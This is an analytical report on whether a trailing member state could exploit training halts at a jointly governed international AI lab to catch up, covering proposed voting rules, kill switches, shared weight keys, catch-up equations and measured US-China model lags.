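# Whether a trailing state could use halts of a joint AI lab to catch up

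## What a joint AI lab is and who could halt its training

A joint AI lab is a laboratory that several states own and govern together to train the most advanced AI models. Training a model means feeding it huge amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Whoever has the weights and enough chips can run the model. The chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run models are called compute. Researchers often measure a training run's compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the run takes.

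No joint AI lab exists. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the leading models, and each government worries about falling behind the other. Proponents of a joint lab want to replace this contest with one shared effort that is able to stop. A halt is a decision or physical act that temporarily stops the lab from training more capable models. Safety research and the use of existing models may continue during a halt.

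Members of a joint AI lab would start out unequal. One may have stronger AI companies at home than another, and the weaker member might call for a halt in training to gain time for its own engineers, even if it cites danger as the reason. Judging this risk requires knowing who could bring about a halt. The evidence on that is limited to a handful of written proposals, most of them vague about procedure, and one older joint venture, in satellites.

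### Two designs for a shared lab

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the stricter design, a single facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that matches people at nearly all economically useful work.) Signatory states would outlaw training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require cloud-computing companies to block them. This limit is low. In its *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty on superintelligence, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, gives an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times as much computation by 2025.

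Halts would be routine inside the facility. The staff would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and only then expand them slowly. They would abort a run at signs of dangerous capabilities. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say whether the scientists, a board, or the member governments would decide that a sign is dangerous or a proof good enough. In *Taking control*, a paper written for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2023) adds an emergency system with monitoring, alarm channels and a "kill switch" that would let regulators and world leaders stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. He also wants regular drills, but he does not say how many leaders would have to agree before the switch could be used.

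Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a far more detailed plan. Forethought, a research group, calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI" and models it on Intelsat, the organization the United States and its allies used to build a global satellite network in the 1960s. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. China could join later as an ordinary member, because Forethought presumes that the US would refuse it as a founder. One or more companies would develop the AI under contract. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it would have room to slow down at crucial points. Members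 would need the project's approval to train above 10^27 FLOP outside the lab.

The plan describes its specifics as almost certainly wrong. A footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, also reports the author's growing doubts about whether such a project is desirable at all. Still, this is the plan that gives checkable numbers.

Other work on joint labs covers halts in less detail. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) uses biosafety level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest pathogens, as precedents for running a joint lab. Its published summary mentions contingency measures against global security threats from advanced AI, but no rule for stopping a training run. A related proposal, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, sorts AI into risk tiers. Only a joint lab could develop and run very high-risk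 AI, and nobody could develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures exist. That ban would halt a whole category of AI development, including at the joint lab, but somebody would still have to decide which tier a planned model belongs to.

### Why a halt should take fewer votes than a deployment

It makes sense to make it easier for a lab to stop than to go ahead, because a mistaken halt delays the work but a mistaken deployment may be irreversible. People can copy weights endlessly once they are out, and humans may never regain control of a system that has escaped it.

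*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes rules for who could halt training at a laboratory that the US government would run alone. Its board would make lower-risk, reversible decisions by simple majority and potentially irreversible ones by supermajority. A supermajority would also be needed to let a model past each of several checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before staff start using the model internally, and whenever the model gets new permissions. At every checkpoint the technical team would have to show, with evidence, that continuing is safe, and the project would wait if the board remained unconvinced. Between checkpoints any member of the technical staff could stop a run immediately, but keeping it stopped for longer than about an hour would require approval from more and more senior people.

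The draft treaty that MIRI summarizes has the same tilt, although it sets up no joint lab. A training run above 10^22 FLOP needs the approval of American and Chinese inspectors alike, while the treaty's technical body can pause the run if its findings alarm it. It takes both governments to start and one body of experts to stop. (Each government may veto that body's decisions, so perhaps one of them could lift a pause as well. The summary leaves that unclear.)

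Arithmetic shows why the tilt toward halting is sensible. Let *p* be the chance that the next stage of training is dangerous, *L* the loss if it is and the lab goes ahead, and *C* the loss from a needless halt. Halting has the lower expected loss when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If an accident would be 99 times as bad as a needless halt, the lab should stop once the chance of danger passes 1%. People will rarely agree on whether a risk is nearer 0.5% or 2%, so a rule that requires persuading two-thirds of the members of the danger before a halt would keep the lab running in many cases where it should stop.

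The objection about catching up concerns *C*, the loss a member suffers from a needless halt. The arithmetic assumes that *C* is positive for every member that votes to halt. But suppose one member's own engineers keep working while the lab is halted, and catch up with the leader. That member gains from a needless halt, so its *C* is negative, and it does best to vote for a halt even when it is quite sure that there is no danger. For the leading member, *C* is larger, because it now risks its lead as well as some months of progress. If halts are easy, the member with the lowest threshold decides, and its threshold may be low out of self-interest. The other members could not tell this from its vote, because experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and a member with honest fears would vote the same way.

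In a footnote, Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges a small version of this problem, that insiders might sabotage the project "under the guise of safety concern". She proposes that senior people must approve anything longer than a brief pause or, in a more cautious variant, that staff may only request a pause. This works in an organization with a chain of command, but sovereign states have no superior to approve or refuse a halt.

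### Who could halt the Intelsat-style lab

In Forethought's plan, a country's votes depend on its equity. The US holds 52%, and the eight other founders together hold 15%. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, which are those that keep to the project's limits on training. Later members can buy the remaining 23%, though companies that buy shares get no vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. The plan's summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty in the appendix does not mention this requirement.

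Both versions of the plan list deployment, but not training, as a major decision. Read literally, the plan therefore makes halting a training run an ordinary decision. The US could defeat a motion to halt by 52 to 48 even if every other member supported it, and it could also impose a halt that no other member wanted. As far as voting is concerned, the objection has little force for this lab, because the country with the strongest AI industry controls the decision and the members behind it can only request a halt.

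The draft treaty also requires the lab to follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of conditions that tie further training to safety measures. The policy could require an automatic halt once a model shows a specified dangerous ability. Members have to agree on the policy by supermajority, and the US would need roughly 15 percentage points of the vote from other members to pass it. Weaker members would have their best chance to shape halts at that stage, before anybody knows who will profit from a particular one. If they got each new training run treated as a major decision, any group with more than a third of the votes could hold up training by withholding consent.

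The protection offered by the two-thirds rule depends on how votes are counted, which Forethought leaves open. The US and the eight other founders together hold 67%, just over two-thirds. If everybody else objects, one founder with an average-sized share could block a motion by joining them. But the project would sell the last 23% in stages, some of it to companies without votes. If unsold and company-held shares are not counted, the US has 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds by itself. The US would then be restrained only if it needed the founders' consent, which the draft treaty does not require.

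The original Intelsat handled this more carefully. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US started with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members, which in practice meant some European support. For several of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay a launch for 60 days but could not block it after that if those three sided with the US. Most votes were unanimous anyway. The case is decent evidence that a dominant country will let its partners block decisions if the block is temporary. It is weaker evidence about AI, where much more is at stake than in telephone communications.

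According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, weighted voting makes it easier to get powerful states to join but leaves weaker states more open to exploitation. Weaker states therefore have reason to want a stronger safeguard than votes, and "Intelsat for AGI" would give them two physical sources of leverage.

One way to halt training is the kill switch. Half of the lab's data centers would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and every founding member's leader would have access to switches that shut them down. The purpose is to stop the US from seizing the data centers once the lab has built AGI. Forethought does not settle whether one leader could act alone or several would have to act together. If one is enough, New Zealand could stop a training run that, on the plan's extrapolation, might cost a trillion dollars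 by the end of the decade. If several must act together, the switches would amount to another voting rule, enforced by hardware. The newsletter edition says the US might not accept the switches and suggests a milder variant, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and may destroy its own. A single small founder could not halt the lab that way, and destroying its own compute would hardly help it catch up.

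The founders' second means of control is over the model's weights. If the engineering allows it, the lab would encrypt the weights and give each founding member one part of the key, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Forethought mentions Shamir's secret sharing, a mathematical method that can divide a key into nine pieces so that any six rebuild it while any five reveal nothing. Four founders could therefore keep the model locked for everyone, including the US. This is much more power than they would have in the boardroom, where four average founders other than the US would hold about 7.5% of the votes.

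A refusal to unlock the weights might not halt a training run already in progress. Ordinary training needs readable weights on the chips throughout, so the weights may already be unlocked. In that case, four founders who refused could do nothing until the lab wanted to resume from a stored copy or build on an older model. The plan gives no procedure for this situation.

China could not halt training on its own. As a later member, it could buy at most 23% of the equity and would get a small share of the 10% set aside for countries in good standing. Together these would fall short of the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. China would also hold no piece of the weights and have no access to the switches.

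### Near rivals and distant partners

A member's stand-alone capability is the most capable AI it could train and run by itself if the joint lab closed today. The leading member has higher stand-alone capability than the trailing member. Comparing the models that members currently use would not reveal who is behind, because all members may be using the same one.

Suppose two countries, A and B, both work with the joint lab's newest model every day, and then the lab closes. A's companies have the chips, data and researchers to train and run a model that is just as good, while B's companies can only do what A's could do twelve months ago. A is the leading member, and its raw lead is twelve months. Catch-up time is the number of months A could stand still before B drew level. It could be shorter than twelve months, because B can learn from what A has already done, or longer, if B has fewer chips.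 A third member, C, has almost no AI companies. C is much further behind than B, but a halt helps it less because it has little capacity to use the time to catch up.

Catching up takes a national program, meaning AI development that a member state or its companies carry out outside the joint lab. B is a near rival with a large national program. China would be in B's position in any joint lab that included the US. Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose such a lab in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. It might be a merger of OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and both governments would channel their AI investments into it. Goldstein and Salib welcome the flow of ideas between the two sides and would split the compute for running the models about equally. Under their proposal, neither country needs to fear the other as long as the joint lab remains the best in the world, because both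 have access to the best model. A halt weakens that assurance, because each country's national program starts to matter again once the joint lab stops advancing.

Goldstein and Salib argue that a country falling behind in a race for decisive military technology has a strong incentive to attack the leader before it is too late. They do not discuss halts, but their argument suggests that a near rival might vote for one insincerely, since doing so would be far less risky than starting a preventive war.

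C is a distant partner, and most of the founders on Forethought's list look more like C than like B. If New Zealand somehow stopped the lab for six months, it would still have no frontier AI of its own at the end. It might want the delay for other reasons, such as giving its economy time to adjust or gaining something to bargain with, but not to catch up with the US. Two things could change this. First, the plan raises the possibility that the democracies outside the US build a common program, an "Airbus for AGI", which might turn several distant partners into one near rival. Second, half of the lab's data centers would be in these countries, and a host that kept the chips when the lab closed would have far more stand-alone capability than when it joined. For now, the objection applies mainly to the near rival.

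The plan gives the physical means of halting training mostly to countries that could do little to catch up during a halt. The most likely close rival could vote for a halt but could not win the vote. A US–Chinese lab in which either side could stop the work would be far more vulnerable to a trailing state using halts to catch up.

The power to halt a joint lab helps a trailing member catch up only if the halt narrows the gap, which depends on four things. The first is whether national programs continue while the lab is stopped. If they all stop too, the gap stays the same. The second is what leaks out of the lab. A follower progresses partly through its own research, which uses its own compute and researchers, and partly through diffusion, which is the spread of knowledge developed at the frontier, by any route. Stolen or shared weights could hand over much of the lead at once. The third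 is how long the halt lasts, since a near rival a year behind will not get far in two weeks. The fourth is what the leading member does. It could wait, leave the lab, or attempt a breakout, which means resuming capability work, openly or secretly, while the others still observe the halt. The trailing member could attempt a breakout too. In either case, the others have only a limited response window, the time in which they can answer a breakout before it succeeds.

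## How fast a follower closes the gap on a halted leader

Suppose a joint lab halts while one member's national program is six months behind it. The program would catch up in about six months if it does all its own research. If it relies mostly on the lab's discoveries, it could take twice as long, because the halted lab makes no new ones.

Nobody has timed a follower catching up with a halted AI developer. Existing estimates rest on a formal model, whose two main numbers come from forecasters' judgment, and on measured gaps between today's developers.

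### The catch-up equations

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that each develop advanced AI. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, mainly asks whether the rivals could keep an agreement to pause, but he starts with a simpler case in which one country stops and the other continues.

Capability is a single number in this model. The gap, *G*, is the leader's capability minus the follower's. The follower advances at the speed

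*a* + *δG*

Here *a* is the follower's own research and *δG* is diffusion, which closes a share *δ* of the gap each month. The follower copies quickly when it is far behind, then more slowly as it catches up and has less left to learn from the leader.

As long as both countries advance at the same speed, the gap stays constant. Once the leader halts, nothing adds to the gap any more, and it shrinks by the follower's whole speed:

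d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + *δG*)

To solve this, add the constant *a*/*δ* to the gap. The sum *G* + *a*/*δ* shrinks by the same proportion every month, the way a radioactive sample decays. If *G*₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt, the gap after *t* months is therefore

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*) e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*

The follower draws level when this reaches zero. Solving for *t* gives the catch-up time, *T*:

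*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δG*₀ / *a*

The quantity *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. Diffusion's share of the total is *u*/(1 + *u*), so if *u* is 4, diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress.

A follower that was keeping pace before the halt covered ground at the speed *a* + *δG*₀, so the raw lead is *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves an expression in *u* alone:

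*T* / raw lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

When *u* is close to zero, this ratio is about 1, and a follower with a six-month lag needs about six months to catch up. The ratio rises without limit as *u* increases. If diffusion supplies half of the follower's progress, closing the six-month lag takes 8.3 months, and if it supplies 90%, closing the lag takes more than 15 months. A follower with no research of its own would never fully catch up, because each month it would close a fixed fraction of the remaining gap.

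### Six months behind, twelve months to catch up

Gan's central case has a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. The ratio is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplied about 80% of the follower's progress before the halt, and its own research 20%. The equations also give the path the follower takes:

| Months after the halt | Gap left (% of the starting gap) | Follower's speed (% of its speed at the halt) | Diffusion's share of that speed |
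|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| 3 | 59 | 67 | 70% |
| 6 | 31 | 45 | 55% |
| 9 | 12 | 30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 20 | 0% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the rest. By the end, it has nothing left to copy and progresses at a fifth of its earlier speed.

In these figures, the follower's own research proceeds at a constant pace. In Gan's full calibration, that research speeds up because compute keeps growing during the halt and better models make the follower's researchers more productive. Diffusion's initial share is almost the same, at 81%, and diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month.

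The split between diffusion and the follower's own research depends heavily on the size of the lead. If the catch-up time stays at twelve months and the raw lead is only four, diffusion must have supplied 94% of the follower's progress and its own research 6%. If the lead is eight months, diffusion supplied 58% and own research 42%, a share seven times as large. A smaller lead implies more dependence on diffusion because a follower that is just four months behind and still needs a year to close the gap can hardly be doing any research of its own.

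The result that a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its raw lead depends on copying slowing down as the gap narrows, which Gan assumes and does not test against data. If every discovery instead reached the follower exactly six months after the leader made it, the follower would receive the leader's last discovery six months after the halt and draw level then, however little research it did itself. Real diffusion probably combines both patterns. A published method can spread all at once after a delay, while the know-how needed to get the last bit of performance out of a model may spread slowly and incompletely.

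### Followers that do their own research

Diffusion makes a follower look stronger than it is, because it can keep pace with a moving leader without being able to advance alone. The opposite case is a follower that copies nothing. For this case Gan derives a separate formula, which allows for growing compute:

*T* = (1/*γ*) ln[1 + (1 − e^(−*γL*)) / *κ*]

*L* is the follower's lag in months of the leader's full-speed progress, and *κ* is the follower's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's. Research capacity is the speed of research that a given amount of compute supports. Gan assumes that a country must quadruple its research compute to double its research capacity, so compute that doubles every six months doubles research capacity every year. Research capacity therefore grows at a rate *γ* of (ln 2)/12 per month.

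A follower six months behind a halted leader catches up in 4.4 months if it has the same compute as the leader. It takes less than six months because it repeats the leader's last six months of work with more compute than the leader had at the time. With half the leader's compute, it takes exactly six months.

Gan also works out the cases in between, shown below. In each row, the follower is six months behind when the halt starts. Gan assumes that compute scales with the square of research speed, so the third column is the square of the second.

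| Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Speed of its own research (leader = 1) | Compute needed for that research (leader = 100%) | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 1.7% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 7% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 18% | 7.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 |

All five followers would look equally far behind on the day of the halt, but one needs nearly three times as long as another to catch up. A joint lab that tracked only the size of its lead could badly misjudge how much time it had.

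A distant partner would take much longer to catch up. For a member that is 24 months behind and has a fifth of the leader's research capacity, the formula gives a catch-up time of about 27 months, so it would gain nothing decisive from a six-month halt. Under Gan's assumption, however, a member needs only a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute to have a fifth of the leader's research capacity. A member with a fifth of the compute would have about 45% of the research capacity and could close the same gap in about 17 months.

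### A leader that slows down instead of stopping

A joint lab worried about its next model might slow down rather than halt. Let the leader advance at a steady speed *ν*. Each month it adds *ν* to the gap and the follower takes away *a* + *δG*. The gap moves toward the level at which the two balance:

*G*\* = (*ν* − *a*) / *δ*

If *ν* is at least as large as *a*, this level is not negative and the follower never overtakes. If *ν* is smaller than *a*, the follower overtakes if both programs run for long enough. The threshold is therefore *a*, the speed of the follower's own research. Diffusion does not affect the threshold, because a follower that has caught up has nothing to copy from the leader.

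In the central case, the follower's own research advances it at a fifth of both countries' earlier speed. A leader that drops to a tenth of its earlier speed loses its lead after about 16 months, compared with 12 if it stops completely. A leader that drops to half speed never loses its lead, but the lead shrinks toward 37% of its original size. If the leader has to stop completely once the lead is near that size, the follower catches up in just under seven months instead of 12. Slowing down can therefore use up much of the time the leader would have for a later halt, even though it stays ahead while slowed.

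In Gan's full calibration, a leader at full speed spends half of its compute on making models more capable. It could cut this to about 0.86% of its compute and still stay ahead, but at 0.5% the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. The threshold is low because the calibrated follower can do little alone and because research speed rises only with the square root of compute. For the follower in the third row of the table above, the same calculation gives about 9%. A lab that kept a small research program running to protect its lead would need to know which kind of follower it faced.

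### Where the twelve months come from

The central case takes its numbers from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. The post discusses whether the US could slow its own AI companies without losing to China. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Its reason is that much of China's progress comes from algorithms discovered in the US and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would have no newer models to distill and fewer new algorithms to adopt.

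This is a sensible argument for a catch-up time longer than the raw lead, but the post does not show how the forecasters derived twelve months from it. They say their proposals came from less than a week of brainstorming. Gan's 80% is the diffusion share that makes the forecasters' lead and catch-up time consistent with each other, and he says he has not measured it directly, so it does not independently support their estimate.

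Two other sources give evidence that diffusion matters. *Why America Wins*, an earlier piece by the same group, the AI Futures Project, argues that algorithmic secrets leak constantly because companies read each other's papers, study each other's models and hire each other's researchers. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint report on Chinese models, which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Neither source establishes whether the share is 50% or 80%, which in these equations is the difference between eight months and twelve.

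The earlier piece also gives a reason to think twelve months is too long. It estimates that in 2024 the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a fifth of the US share, and expects these shares to stay roughly the same through 2027. But in Gan's central case, the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. A follower with 18%, much closer to the estimated ratio, catches up in 7.6 months.

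The comparison is rough because national totals include chips that run existing models for customers or have nothing to do with frontier AI, and Chinese companies may use a smaller share of their chips for research. But a government that wanted to use a halt to catch up could pool the chips its companies now hold separately, as China does in the scenario in *Why America Wins*. China's single project there has 10% of the world's compute and the leading American one has 15 to 20%, so the Chinese project has at least half as much. A nearly sixtyfold difference in effective research compute is hard to reconcile with either ratio. For a near rival that mobilized during a halt, seven or eight months seems at least as plausible as twelve.

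### How far apart the developers are today

The size of the raw lead is much easier to check. Evaluators test a follower's newest model and count the months since the leading developers first released one as good. Many evaluators compare open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, with closed ones. This comparison only roughly measures how far China trails the US, because American companies release open models too, but the strongest open models of 2026 have been mostly Chinese.

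In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a margin of error from 148 to 159. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158. On its own, Kimi K2.6's score fits a lag of more than eight months or no lag at all. Averaging over several models reduces this uncertainty, but a difference of a month between two estimates still means little.

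The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has reported longer lags. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. The model was similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. At cyber tasks, such as finding ways to exploit software flaws, it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

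Cyber ability is one of the dangers that might lead a joint lab to halt, so the lag there matters. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. A newer result from October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, puts the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The same page reports a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photos of half-built furniture.

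Other observers think the gap has nearly closed. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found in October 2026 that the best Chinese model trailed the American leaders by only 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argues that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, overturned the belief that Chinese models lag by six to eight months.

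A gap in scores is not the same as a gap in months. When a test becomes easy for every good model, the scores bunch together near the top and hide the differences between models. In CAISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 was roughly level with the best American models on three sets of competition mathematics problems. On a private test that involves rewriting a software tool in another programming language, it scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A developer cannot train its model on a test it has never seen, so the private result is probably the better guide. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds more generally that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside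 hosting companies, which may degrade their performance.

Kimi K3 did worse on hard cyber tests than on general rankings. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Another test asks models to turn known flaws in a web browser's engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 achieved full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the strongest models. The assessment does not convert these differences into a lag in months.

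On balance, the measurements support a raw lead of four to eight months, and more likely six to eight for the abilities that matter in a halt. The lead may be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls on chips, difficulties with Chinese hardware and software, and a crackdown on distillation.

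### What the measured gaps leave out

Nearly all of these comparisons use release dates, but developers also have unreleased models. If the leader finishes its models three months before releasing them and the follower releases its own at once, a public gap of six months is a gap of nine. If both hold their models back for three months, the public gap is accurate. This matters for a joint lab because a halt freezes it at its best internal model, which could be well ahead of anything outsiders have tested.

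A more basic problem is that a steady lag doesn't show what would happen if the leader stopped. A follower that stays consistently six months behind might be copying almost everything or almost nothing, so it could take six months to catch up or more than fifteen. To tell these cases apart, one would need to see diffusion change while the follower's own research stayed the same. The crackdown on distillation that Ahmed describes is close to such a test, and a wider gap afterward would suggest that Chinese developers had depended heavily on copying. But chip restrictions, which reduce their own research, have tightened at the same time, so the two effects would be difficult to separate.

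The measurements also compare single companies, but the follower in a halt could be a whole state. A government can merge teams, move chips from serving customers to research, and spend more when it sees an opening. Gan's follower keeps to a fixed path whatever the leader does, which he lists among the paper's limitations. A trailing state that called for a halt to catch up would presumably have prepared for it, so its research could speed up on the day the lab stopped.

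### From two rival countries to one lab

Gan calls his calibration illustrative and says its numbers are not estimates of any country's capabilities. The paper has not been peer reviewed. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all of it himself. The equations for constant speeds are short enough to verify with pen and paper. The full calibration is harder to trust because it describes a future period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems. As models improve during that period, research becomes ten times as fast for the same compute, and nobody knows whether a lag measured in 2026 would still hold.

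Gan does not discuss joint labs. Applying his equations to one requires treating the lab as the leader and the trailing member's national program as the follower. The trailing member's engineers may work inside the lab, so knowledge would probably reach its national program faster than it travels between rivals, which would raise *δ*. The lab would also absorb researchers and chips that the member could otherwise use at home, which would lower *a*. For a given gap, faster diffusion shortens the catch-up time and weaker domestic research lengthens it, so the net effect depends on how the lab is set up.

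Matching the joint lab's newest model would not necessarily bring the trailing member level with the leading member, because their relative standing depends on their stand-alone capabilities. If the leading member's companies also stop work during the halt, the catch-up time is a reasonable estimate of how long drawing level would take. If they keep working, the leader has not halted, and the overtaking threshold applies instead, with *ν* as the speed of those companies. To stay ahead, they would only need to progress as fast as the trailing member's own research.

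## Whether national programs go on during a halt

Every member shares the joint lab's results, so during a halt the members' relative position changes only through their national programs. If the leading member's program advances at speed *v*₁ and the trailing member's at speed *v*₂, the gap in stand-alone capability changes by *v*₁ − *v*₂ each month. The lab's own speed does not affect the gap, as long as no knowledge or weights leave the lab during the halt.

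During a halt, all national programs could stop, with inspectors confirming it, all could continue, all could continue up to a limit, or one could continue secretly while the others stop. Nobody has tried any of these with AI. The evidence consists of calculations with invented numbers, a few written proposals, one long scenario with its readers' objections, and a halt in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, during which the weapons laboratories stayed open.

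### If every national program stops

If a halt stops national programs as well as the joint lab, a trailing member stays as far behind as before. It would gain nothing by calling for a halt to catch up, and it would wait for the lab's next model like everyone else. Under the MAGIC consortium, the restriction on national programs would be permanent, because members would outlaw large training runs anywhere else.

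The most detailed rules for a general stop come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which was drafted at MIRI for a coalition led by the US and China and does not include a joint lab. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit for counting AI compute. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, with compliance checked mainly through interviews and whistleblowers.

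Even if all training stopped, the gap could still change, because a member's stand-alone capability depends on its chips as well as its know-how. Suppose the leader starts the halt with 100 units of compute and the follower with 20, and over two years the leader adds 20 units and the follower 40. The leader would go from having five times the follower's compute to having twice as much, even though neither had trained anything. The gap could just as easily widen, since the leader may have better access to chips.

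Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group behind the twelve-month catch-up estimate, raises a related problem in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarized for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argues that if an agreement to hold back AI broke down after some years, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as before. He proposes destroying the data centers built after the agreement began. This would restore the old balance of chips, but engineers would keep what they had learned in the meantime.

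### If every national program carries on

If national programs go on during a halt, the balance between members depends on how much compute each has put into the lab. Suppose the leading member has 100 units of compute and puts 90 into the lab, while the trailing member has 20 and puts in 10. When the lab halts, each can use only the 10 units it kept at home. The leader loses its five-to-one advantage until it reclaims its share of the lab's compute.

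If the leader had put in only 50 units, it would have 50 at home against the follower's 10. That is five to one again, exactly the ratio before anybody joined the lab. What counts is the fraction each member keeps at home. If the leader has *R* times the follower's total compute and commits a share *c*₁ of it, and the follower commits a share *c*₂, the leader's advantage at home during a halt is

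*R* × (1 − *c*₁) / (1 − *c*₂)

Equal shares leave the ratio unchanged. The next table adds two more variations and converts compute into research speed, using Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the speed.

| Leader's units in the lab (of 100) | Follower's units in the lab (of 20) | Units at home, leader : follower | Leader's research speed (follower = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10 : 10 | 1.0 |
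| 50 | 10 | 50 : 10 | 2.2 |
| 90 | 18 | 10 : 2 | 2.2 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 : 20 | 0.7 |

In the first row, where the members have equal compute at home, the leader's national program keeps its head start and does as much research as the follower's, so only diffusion between the programs shrinks the gap. At the rate in Gan's full calibration, about half of the gap would remain after six months and a little over a quarter after a year, and the follower would never fully catch up. In the last row, the follower's own research is faster than the leader's, so it overtakes the leader if the halt lasts long enough. With 50 units at home, the leader stays ahead permanently, though diffusion may shrink its lead.

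The figures probably overstate the leader's loss because they leave out the chips that serve customers. The member with the larger AI industry has more of these chips to switch to research in an emergency. A country that has sent nine-tenths of its best engineers to the lab is also short of engineers at home, and spare chips won't fix that, although engineers can return sooner than a data center can change hands.

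The more of their compute the members commit to the joint lab, the less their starting ratio predicts their relative positions during a halt. Suppose that in the US–Chinese lab Goldstein and Salib propose, the leader keeps one of its 100 units of compute at home and the follower keeps two of its 20. Both have put at least nine-tenths of their compute into the lab, but the follower has twice as much at home when the lab halts. A deep merger gives the members the least reason to compete while the lab is running, but during a halt their positions depend on small remainders that nobody worried about when they signed the agreement.

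### If everyone may work up to a limit

A common limit formally treats the members alike but helps the one that is behind. Once the leader reaches the limit, it must stop, while the follower can keep advancing without breaking any rule. How much the follower gains depends on where the limit is set. If it is below the follower's present level, neither side can advance and the gap stays the same. If it is between the two, the follower catches up only as far as the limit, and the leader keeps the rest of its lead. If it is at the leader's level, the follower eventually draws even. For a near rival six months behind, this would take roughly seven to twelve months by the catch-up formula.

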